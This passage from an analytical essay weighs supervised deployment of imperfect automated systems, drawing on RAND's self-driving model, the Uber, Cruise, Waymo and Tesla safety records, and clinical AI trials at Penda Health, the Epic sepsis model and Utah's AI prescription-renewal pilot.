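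| Cars go on sale | How safe they are compared with human drivers | Years' worth of deaths prevented by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10% safer, rising to 90% by 2035 | 21.0 |
| 2020 | 10% safer, rising to 90% only by 2040 | 20.5 |
| 2020 | 10% safer, with no further improvement | 2.4 |
| 2020 | 10% more dangerous, rising to 90% safer by 2035 | 20.9 |
| 2040 | 90% safer from the start | 10.8 |

If use did nothing to speed up improvement, so that cars became 90% safer in 2040 under either policy, early release would still prevent 9.7 more years' worth of deaths than waiting, compared with its full advantage of 10.2. Faster learning therefore accounts for only about 5% of the advantage in this pair of futures. The rest comes from starting sales 20 years earlier, because automated cars already cover 40% of all miles by 2040.

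The benefit of early release depends heavily on the cars improving. Cars that stayed 10% safer forever would prevent only 2.4 years' worth of deaths, far fewer than waiting would. Early release saves lives in these scenarios because a large fleet is already on the road when the cars become good, and the cars already sold improve along with the new ones. With no updates and no replacement of old cars, the total falls from 21.0 to 16.2 years' worth.

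RAND's estimate also depends on learning by use because it assumes that nearly perfect cars would take 20 more years, until 2040, to arrive if nobody could buy the imperfect ones. Waiting would look much better if testing and small trials could produce them sooner. In the simplified version, waiting does at least as well as early release if the cars are ready within about six years and buyers then adopt them at the faster pace. If buyers adopt the safer cars no faster than they would the imperfect ones, the delay has to be less than one year. The length of the delay is the main point on which the estimate could be wrong, and the crash records of driverless taxi fleets now offer some evidence about it.

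Adoption is just as uncertain. Consumers could not in fact buy such a car in 2020. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) projects new registrations to 2050 by combining expert interviews with a standard model of how new products spread, and still describes the uncertainties as high. The study updates one of RAND's inputs but does not re-estimate the deaths.

### Knowing that a car is 10% safer

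All three policies assume that a regulator can tell when a car has reached the required level. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a hundred cars would need about 2,300 years of driving to show a 10% reduction in deaths. RAND concedes that there is no accepted way to judge whether a car is safer than a human driver. Within weeks, a blogger who disclaimed any expertise in modelling raised the same objection in *Rand's AV Study* (2017), doubting that anyone credible could identify when the cars become safer than people. The following year, Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues proposed measures for each stage of a car's development in RAND's *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (2018), but noted that companies guard their data closely.

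In RAND's model, overestimating how safe the cars are at first does surprisingly little harm, because few people own one in the early years. If the cars sold in 2020 turned out to be 10% more dangerous than human drivers and then improved as expected, they would still prevent 20.9 years' worth of deaths. If they never improved, the mistake would do more harm. The same arithmetic would also justify knowingly selling cars that are worse than human drivers, as long as they were sure to improve. The 10% threshold therefore can't come from the total number of deaths, and must rest on a view about which risks it is fair to impose on people now for the sake of people later.

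The average driver is also an odd standard because the average includes drunk drivers. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers cover only a small share of the miles, sober drivers have fatal crashes at roughly 59% of the average rate. A car that is 10% safer than average has them at 90% of the average rate, or about one and a half times the rate for sober drivers. Such cars would save lives if they replaced a cross-section of all drivers, but they could increase deaths if careful drivers bought them first.

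An average can also hide a shift in who gets hurt, for example if a fleet protects its passengers well but hits more pedestrians. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) looks at an industry white paper that aims for fewer crashes than the average human driver but defines safety as the absence of risks that are unreasonable by society's moral standards. The link between the goal and the definition is unclear, and a car could meet the goal without being safe under the definition.

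### The backlash outside the model

People may react much more strongly to a death caused by a machine than to one caused by a driver. Groves raised this himself when he told a reporter, "Maybe the whole technology would get put on ice for 20 years" (Consumer Watchdog, *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*). Kalra and Groves don't list public backlash among the model's inputs. A user could imitate a backlash by slowing adoption, but the model doesn't make one more likely when the cars on sale are less safe.

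The study's results favour the 10% policy in the long run, yet it ends by suggesting that a middle ground may save the most lives, and Kalra told RAND's magazine much the same. Christopher Morrison, an injury researcher at the University of Pennsylvania who was not involved in the study, told Medical Xpress (2017) that its statistical arguments make sense but that people's tolerance for machine error will also matter. The middle-ground recommendation therefore depends on a judgement about public opinion that the study's 500 futures did not test.

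The simplified version gives an idea of how likely a backlash would have to be for waiting to save more lives. Suppose early release provokes a 20-year freeze, after which sales and improvement resume from the same point. Early release then prevents only 7.5 years' worth of deaths by 2070, but on average it still does better than waiting until 2040 unless the chance of the freeze is above about three in four. If the backlash ended the technology for good and no lives were saved, the threshold would be about one in two. These calculations assume that nobody turns against the safer cars in 2040, which favours waiting.

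So the fear of a backlash is a weak reason to wait 20 years but a much better reason to wait two. Moving the whole schedule back by two years loses about 1.4 years' worth of prevented deaths, or 7% of the total. A two-year supervised trial would be worth the delay if it removed a 7% chance that the public would reject the cars for good.

### Consumer sales and supervised trials

RAND compared three policies for when ordinary people could buy the cars, and even the most permissive begins after the stage of testing with a trained person in the driver's seat. The estimate is therefore evidence against waiting until the cars are nearly perfect, but it provides little evidence on whether a company should run a supervised trial before selling them. RAND argues against stopping at trials because small fleets with safety drivers collect miles too slowly for the cars to learn much.

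Measuring death rates also requires large numbers of cars. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. If automated cars covered 2% of that distance, they would travel the 51 billion miles needed to confirm a 10% improvement in less than a year. If they turned out to be 10% more dangerous than human drivers, a year on that scale would cause about 75 extra deaths. A regulator could hold sales near that level until the death figures came in, much like the cap on scale in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, which the regulator raises as it learns. But a major software update halfway through the year would leave the regulator with figures for a version no longer in use.

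## What supervised driving on public roads has shown

Uber, Cruise and Waymo each began testing automated cars on American roads with trained employees inside, who were supposed to take over when the software failed. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Cruise removed its safety drivers and later lost its permits after a crash in 2023. Waymo, which grew out of the Google test fleet that Bishop discussed, now runs thousands of driverless taxis. Tesla sells its driving software to ordinary owners, who supervise it themselves.

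### Uber's safety driver

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with an operator in the driving seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

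The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and something else, and discarded her earlier positions with each change. It also had no way to represent a person crossing the road away from a crosswalk, so it never predicted her path. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had designed the system to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false, and to leave emergencies to the operator. The operator had a television programme streaming on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman.

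An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, which the investigators thought was probably enough. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and attributed many of the contributing factors to Uber.

Uber gave its operators three weeks of training, banned them from using phones and filmed them with a camera in each car. But supervisors rarely looked at the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in the 11 months to February 2018, which should have suggested that there were more. The investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed video of the operator in the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had earned a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. Earlier on the evening of the crash, on the same stretch of road,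 she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

Uber had removed two other safeguards. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. Cruise was still using two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's path. Its standard braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

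Uber's trial also did badly at finding faults. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block, yet the software didn't account for pedestrians doing this. Uber changed that after the crash, and in a simulation the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. A test with a dummy on a closed track could have exposed the same fault, so the Tempe crash is a poor example of harm that led to knowledge testing couldn't provide. Arizona hadn't asked Uber to apply for permission or to explain how it would keep operators alert.

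The NTSB blamed the operator's distraction on automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that seldom fails. Research on air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring has found the same effect, and people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. In a hypothetical trial, a car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and its operator catches 99% of them, so one gets through every 10,000 miles. If engineers then make the mistakes a hundred times rarer, but the operator relaxes and catches only half of them, one gets through every 20,000 miles, which only halves the rate of uncaught mistakes. Safety drivers are therefore least useful late in a trial, when a clean record is most likely to persuade a company that it needs fewer of them.

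After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and fitted a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

### What Cruise told the regulators

By the autumn of 2023, General Motors' Cruise was running cars in San Francisco with no one inside to supervise them, and California had recently let it charge for rides. On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. According to prosecutors, the car ran over her and stopped, failed to detect her underneath, and then tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet (Local News Matters, 2024).

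Pulling over after a collision is normally the right thing to do, but it is terrible when someone is under the car. Test designers could easily overlook that combination, so this is the kind of fault that real use is supposed to expose. A safety driver would probably have known that the car had just run somebody over.

Regulators could learn from the crash only if Cruise described it fully. Its staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day but did not disclose that the car had moved again, according to the DMV's grounds for suspension, in a document from the California Public Utilities Commission. A Cruise spokesperson told the press that the company had shared its video swiftly and proactively. But the written report Cruise sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, also left out the dragging, according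 to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million. Cruise later accepted responsibility for submitting a false report to influence the investigation and agreed to pay another $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, with immediate effect and no end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). A full account on 3 October might have let the DMV act almost three weeks sooner. Until the suspension, other Cruise cars were still on the road and could have made the same manoeuvre.

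The suspension moved Cruise back a stage, since the company could still test with a safety driver, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California*. The DMV had already taken a milder step after an earlier incident with a fire truck, when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet, InsideEVs reported. So a regulator can shrink a driving trial as well as stop it. Cruise halted its operations after the suspension, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

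### Waymo's crash rate without a driver

Waymo's first million miles with no human driver included two collisions that the police would normally record, according to Waymo (2023). By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million such miles, most of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The cars still have some supervision, since they can request advice from a remote employee in confusing situations and Waymo has to report its crashes to NHTSA.

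Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer crashes that injure anyone, and 95% fewer that seriously injure or kill someone, than human drivers over the same distance. The table breaks down the injury crashes by type, including crashes that other drivers caused.

| Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
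| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

These figures don't show harm shifting from passengers to pedestrians. The smallest gain is in rear-end crashes, probably because even a carefully driven car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

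Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. Crash rates differ between districts, so they weighted the benchmark towards the places where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury figures, because NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

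The serious-injury result depends on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars were in about three, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. Three observed crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 at 95% confidence, so the true reduction could be between 85% and 99%. For all injury crashes, with about 183 against an expected 1,024, the range is 79% to 85%. These ranges account only for chance, not for errors in the benchmark. For instance, the benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

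The average rate also includes drunk drivers. Sober drivers have fatal crashes at about 59% of that rate. If the same is true of serious crashes, sober drivers would have had 34 where Waymo had three, which is still a very large difference.

Waymo's own researchers did this work. Journals have peer-reviewed the method and earlier results covering up to 56.7 million miles, and Waymo posts its crash list and mileage so others can repeat the calculation. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used claims data from 25 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving the newest cars. That study was still under review. Errors in the benchmark would have to be very large to erase differences of this size.

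There is much less evidence on deaths. Waymo's mileage is still just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock say even a fleet with no fatal crashes would need. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

### Faults that the crash rate does not show

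The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* describes two NHTSA investigations into reports that Waymo cars were passing stopped school buses, where children may be crossing. The first began in October 2025. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six more. Waymo installed a software fix across the fleet by November 2025 and issued a formal recall in December. NHTSA opened the second investigation in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

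A closed-track test with a bus could have shown whether the cars stop. Use on public roads revealed a less obvious fault, which was that cars stopped and then set off again. It also revealed that the repair had not worked, which a company relying on its own tests might have missed.

The earlier invented example assumes that developers repair every flaw they find. If half of all repairs fail, whether testing or use found the flaw, the expected harm rises from 2.1 to 6.1 units if the trial is permitted, and from 7p to 8.5p if it is restricted. Permitting the trial is then safer only if p, the chance of release anyway, is above about 0.72, rather than 0.30. A trial that ends when the developer announces a fix is therefore much less useful than one that continues until the fix has been shown to work.

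Waymo's cars also had a series of faults on freeways, which the human benchmark excludes. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the company recalled thousands of cars earlier in 2026 after some drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November, citing three cars that had entered construction zones near Burlingame and another that had tried to get past a police car slowing the traffic.

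On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, a problem for which Waymo had no fix yet. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo filed it after a collision in which something briefly blocked a car's view of the officer whose directions it was following (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The Machine Record puts the number of cars at 3,871, while Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts it at 4,488.

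Waymo said that the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have raised its crash rate. But a car that repeatedly enters closed lanes without hitting anyone may still kill a road worker later. Citations, police reports and complaints from schools can reveal this kind of fault long before crash statistics do.

Remote staff can make mistakes too. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* describes a car that stopped behind a school bus in January 2026, then drove on after a remote employee wrongly told it that no children were present. Head Topics is an aggregator, so this account needs confirming. In the same month, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating that collision.

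### Tesla owners as supervisors

Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Uber's operator had the same task, but Tesla's drivers are customers, with no shift limits and no manager to review the video.

The NTSB investigated crashes involving this kind of driver assistance in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. In both, it included driver inattention and overreliance on the automation in the probable cause. Tesla later recalled about 2.03 million cars to strengthen the checks that keep drivers attentive. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion on Full Self-Driving. Nine crashes, one of them fatal, led it to begin a more detailed investigation of about 3.2 million cars in March 2026, as Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still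 hitting police cars* explains. NHTSA is examining whether the software detects when glare or dust obscures its cameras and then warns the driver properly.

A driver may also be unable to respond to a warning. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through the cones and flares of a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, although investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*, a Vietnamese article on an investigation by NBC News, describes dozens of videos of Tesla drivers who appeared to be sleeping. Some owners defeat the cabin camera with sunglasses or a folded banknote. The videos show that the safeguard is easy to get round, but they can't show how common this is because people choose what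 to post.

Human supervision can also fail when the driver intervenes wrongly. In a fatal crash that the NTSB examined in July 2026, it found that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). A crash report that mentions the system is therefore weak evidence that the software was at fault.

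The public record makes it hard to draw further conclusions. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more deadly crashes found in heavily redacted federal filings. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two in which the cars were stopped in live lanes and Tesla had redacted the reasons. Redaction is lawful, unlike Cruise's false report, and Tesla can still learn from its own data, but other carmakers and outside researchers learn very little. The filings also omit the miles driven with the software on, so nobody can use them to calculate a crash rate like Waymo's.

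### The programmes that survived

Waymo has the best record, publishes the most data, and is the company still running a large driverless fleet. Judging supervised deployment by Waymo alone would leave out the companies that did worse or quit. A regulator in 2017 could not have known which applicant would turn out like Waymo and which like Uber, so the decision to permit supervised deployment should be judged by the results of all the companies that received permission.

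Even so, the failures do not seem to outweigh Waymo's gains. A car in Uber's trial killed one woman, and Cruise's car badly injured another, but Waymo's figures imply about 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had. Waymo's taxis reduce injury crashes overall if more than about 18% of their miles replace miles that average human drivers would have driven. This count leaves out smaller programmes, and also Tesla, which has no comparable figure.

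Comparing Waymo with human drivers shows what would have been lost if Waymo had never released its cars, but not what would have been lost by testing them for longer. That second loss depends on how much the cars improved because they were in use, and Waymo's headline figures don't show this because they combine every software version since the start.

According to an older calculation on the same site, Waymo's cars were in 34 crashes in which an airbag went off over their first 71.1 million driverless miles, or 0.48 per million miles. The total by June 2026 was about 80, which leaves roughly 46 for the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. This drop by half is too large to be chance. It fits the idea that cars learn from use, but better machine learning could have produced much of it without any extra miles on the road. Changes in the cities served or in how Waymo counts crashes could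 also have contributed.

Waymo's experience counts against RAND's assumption that nearly perfect cars would not arrive until 2040 without earlier sales to the public. Waymo cut injury crashes by about four-fifths with fewer than 5,000 cars that it controlled itself. But most of that learning came after Waymo removed its safety drivers, and the fleet it learned from would have been much smaller if a regulator had required them to stay.

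No one has compared the same cars in a place that restricted them and a place that allowed them. The closest chance came in November 2026, when California barred Waymo from its freeways while other states still allowed it on theirs. But within about a week, Waymo had stopped freeway driving nationwide.

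## Clinical AI used under a clinician's supervision

Medical researchers often make the kind of comparison that is missing for self-driving cars. They randomly assign patients to a new treatment or the usual care, then follow both groups. Randomisation should make the groups alike in everything else, so the usual-care group shows roughly what would have happened to the treated group without the treatment. For a program that advises clinicians, researchers can randomise the clinicians, so that half use the program and half work without it.

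Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician in Nairobi who examined an infant and heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope, a sign of a possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. She credits an AI tool that double-checks her work, and says that on any other day she would have sent the child home. She may well be right, but with no comparison group, she can only guess what she would have done without the tool. Two studies compared thousands of visits with and without the tool.

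### The first study at Penda Health

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the patient's record to OpenAI's GPT-4o model as the clinician fills it in and flags any concerns, but the clinician still makes every decision. A green tick means the model found no problem, a yellow bell marks a moderate concern, and a red pop-up marks a serious one that the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

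*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinical officers at each of 15 clinics, from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The 57 clinicians with the tool handled 20,589 visits and the 49 without it handled 18,990. (These total 39,579, although the abstract gives 39,849.) A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, graded the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The table shows how much less often the physicians found errors in the tool group, with 95% intervals.

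| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the following seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% (4.5% to 27.3%) | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% (2.7% to 23.6%) | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

Errors were common in both groups. The later figures imply that the graders found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

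In the first month, Penda trained its clinicians but did little to press them to use the tool, and they often ignored it. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the other group, where the tool ran without showing its alerts. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached clinicians individually and told them how they compared with their colleagues. That share fell to 20% in the tool group and stayed at 40% in the other.

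Penda also improved the software. Staff who sat in on visits noticed that alerts were arriving too late. Many simultaneous requests had slowed the system, a problem that tests before launch had not revealed. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. The coaching came soon after this fix, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the change. Chance may also explain part of it, because the intervals for the two periods overlap. A heavier load test might have exposed the slowness, but Penda learned only through real use that clinicians would leave sound advice unread.

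The graders judged written records, which is a weakness. A tool that prompts people to write fuller notes can raise grades without improving care. By the end, the typical note was 600 characters long in the tool group and 490 in the other group. Two physicians grading the same record also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

There was less evidence about how patients fared. Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, and fewer than 40% answered. Of those who did, 3.8% in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' decisions to seek care elsewhere were also a poor guide to the quality of their treatment, because patients given a medicine that graders judged inappropriate were less likely to go elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones.

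Penda and OpenAI ran the study together. OpenAI paid for it, selected the graders and took part in the analysis, so an independent trial was the obvious next step.

### The second trial and patients' health

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published that trial in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation funded it, and researchers from Kenyan and British institutions worked on it with Penda staff. Two authors hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and advice but had no role in the trial.

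Researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an AI tool, and followed up nearly all their patients for 14 days. The main measure was treatment failure, which included coming back with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, or harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the tool group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because randomising clinicians had spread the patients unevenly. At one clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw someone with the tool and 401 saw someone without it.

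The adjusted estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. If that held across Penda's 400,000 yearly visits, withholding the tool for a year would lead to about 2,000 extra failures, with a range from 5,200 extra to 400 fewer. No comparable range exists for Waymo's taxis or Tesla's driving software, because nobody assigned those at random.

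The true benefit may be somewhat larger than the trial measured. The trial began in the same network four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in its comparison group had probably just used the tool for 11 weeks. Clinicians who could see the tool's alerts in the first study had learned from them, as the share of their visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%. Any who remembered those lessons while in the comparison group would have reduced the measured difference between the groups.

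An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 42 somewhat or wholly unsafe. An earlier audit of 100 answers from the tool's first version found none unsafe, though the two versions worked differently. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths during the trial to the tool. However, a record of no harm in 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 1,570, by the formula Kalra and Paddock used for cars. That rate would mean more than 250 harmed patients a year at Penda. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the result does not prove equal safety, and report that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

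The trial measured what happens when clinicians work without the tool, but not what another year of testing would have found. A clinic network could measure that by giving a tool to half of its clinics now and to the other half after a year of further testing, and then comparing harm in both halves over several years.

### The Epic sepsis model

Many hospitals use predictive software that nobody has tested on their patients. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of American hospitals installed a model, built by the records company Epic, that warns staff when a patient seems to be developing it.

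In 2021 Wong and co-authors compared the sepsis model's warnings with what happened to patients. The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives their main figures. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the values reported earlier. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so random guessing would give 0.5.

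*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests of the model produced AUCs between 0.47 and 0.83. A model that works in one hospital can therefore be useless in another. Epic has since built a second version, which performed much better in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. That study covered 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, but most alerts were still false.

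These findings are compatible because most patients never develop sepsis. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients do, and a good model catches 40 of them while wrongly flagging 15% of the rest. Staff then receive 40 correct alerts and about 142 false ones. So many false alarms may lead staff to ignore alerts, a risk Korom and colleagues also mention for tools that raise alerts too easily.

Hundreds of hospitals had the model, but use alone did not reveal the first version's weakness. Researchers needed outcome data to show how badly it could perform. The invented example in which supervised use finds 80% of flaws assumes that someone is comparing the model's predictions with patient outcomes.

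### Silent trials

Before clinicians see a model's alerts, a hospital can test the model on its own patients in a silent trial. The model runs on live cases and records its output, but nobody acts on it. Researchers later compare the output with what the clinicians did and what happened to the patients. This catches errors that come from local patients or record-keeping, which a developer's test data may not contain, and adds little risk for patients beyond the use of their data.

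Penda built a silent mode into AI Consult and used it for the clinicians who did not have the tool. A silent run across all the clinics before launch could probably have revealed the slow responses, since it would have made as many requests as live use. It could not have revealed that clinicians would ignore the alerts. Penda's reviewers found the red alerts generally sound, so a silent trial would have made the tool look ready during a month when it was barely changing what clinicians did. A silent trial also cannot reveal the opposite failure, in which staff follow bad advice because the system is usually right.

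Keeping a system silent can also do harm. During the first study, a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart died after seeing a clinician who did not have access to AI Consult. The tool had produced several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs, and Korom and colleagues judged that the death might have been preventable if the clinician had seen and followed them. In the group whose clinicians had the tool, an infant with low oxygen died during the early weeks, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen. Planners of a silent trial should decide beforehand which alerts are serious enough to show to clinicians.

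In the invented example, the supervised trial causes only 0.1 of the 2.1 units of expected harm, so a silent stage that only finds some of the same flaws sooner prevents very little harm. A silent stage is much more valuable when a single wrong output could kill someone.

### Utah's prescription renewals

On 6 January 2026 Utah agreed to let Doctronic, a health technology company, use an AI system to renew prescriptions. Patients answer questions about their health, and the system either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. Unlike at Penda, where the program checks the clinician, in Utah a doctor checks the system, and the state plans to reduce that checking in stages. The argument for using the system, quoted in Medical Economics (2026), is that people who can't get a timely refill go without their medicine, which for blood pressure pills raises the risk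 of a stroke.

State and federal law do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own requirements for the pilot, and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes opioids and other controlled drugs, stimulants for attention disorders and injections, according to ICT&health's Dutch report *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor*. Medical Economics reports that it also excludes drugs that need regular laboratory tests.

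Accounts differ on how many renewals doctors must approve before the system can act alone. Healthesystems describes a first phase in which a doctor reviews renewals for 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy, and a second in which doctors review renewals for 1,000 patients afterwards. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, also gives 250 patients. The law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, gives 250 renewals for each class of drug, followed by random checks of about 10%. The difference matters because 250 patients across the 192 drugs on the list is about 1.3 per drug, so a mistake that affects only one drug would probably be missed. Even if none of the 250 came to harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as one in 84.

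The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets either side end the pilot at any time and for any reason. If Doctronic breaks its obligations and cannot produce an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement lapses and the state can enforce its normal licensing rules. Doctronic must report every month on how often doctors agreed with the system, and must pass on complaints and any harm it learns of. Utah therefore relies on what the company reports, as California did with Cruise, although patients can also complain directly to the state.

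About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious incidents, according to the office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible vulnerabilities, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. TechTarget reports that in the first published results, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and thought 31% of the escalations were unnecessary, according to Origo's Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

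Doctors disagreed with the system's recommendation to renew in six or seven of every 100 requests. Once doctors review renewals only afterwards, those prescriptions would reach the pharmacy before a doctor had checked them. Whether that is dangerous depends on how often two doctors would disagree about the same request, which nobody has reported. The sample is small and the doctors work for Doctronic, but the state has started an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The reviewers would learn more if they made their own decision before seeing the system's, as in a silent trial, because a doctor who has already read a recommendation may go along with it.

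The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill, and described each agreement as "a controlled test". The pilot is still supervised deployment, because real patients receive the medicine. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board in June to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians. The state continued the pilot but dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

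As long as a doctor approves every prescription renewal, suspending the pilot would prevent little harm and would keep the state from learning how the system behaves. The board has a much stronger case against the second phase, when prescriptions would go out unchecked, but the pilot had not reached that phase by October 2026.

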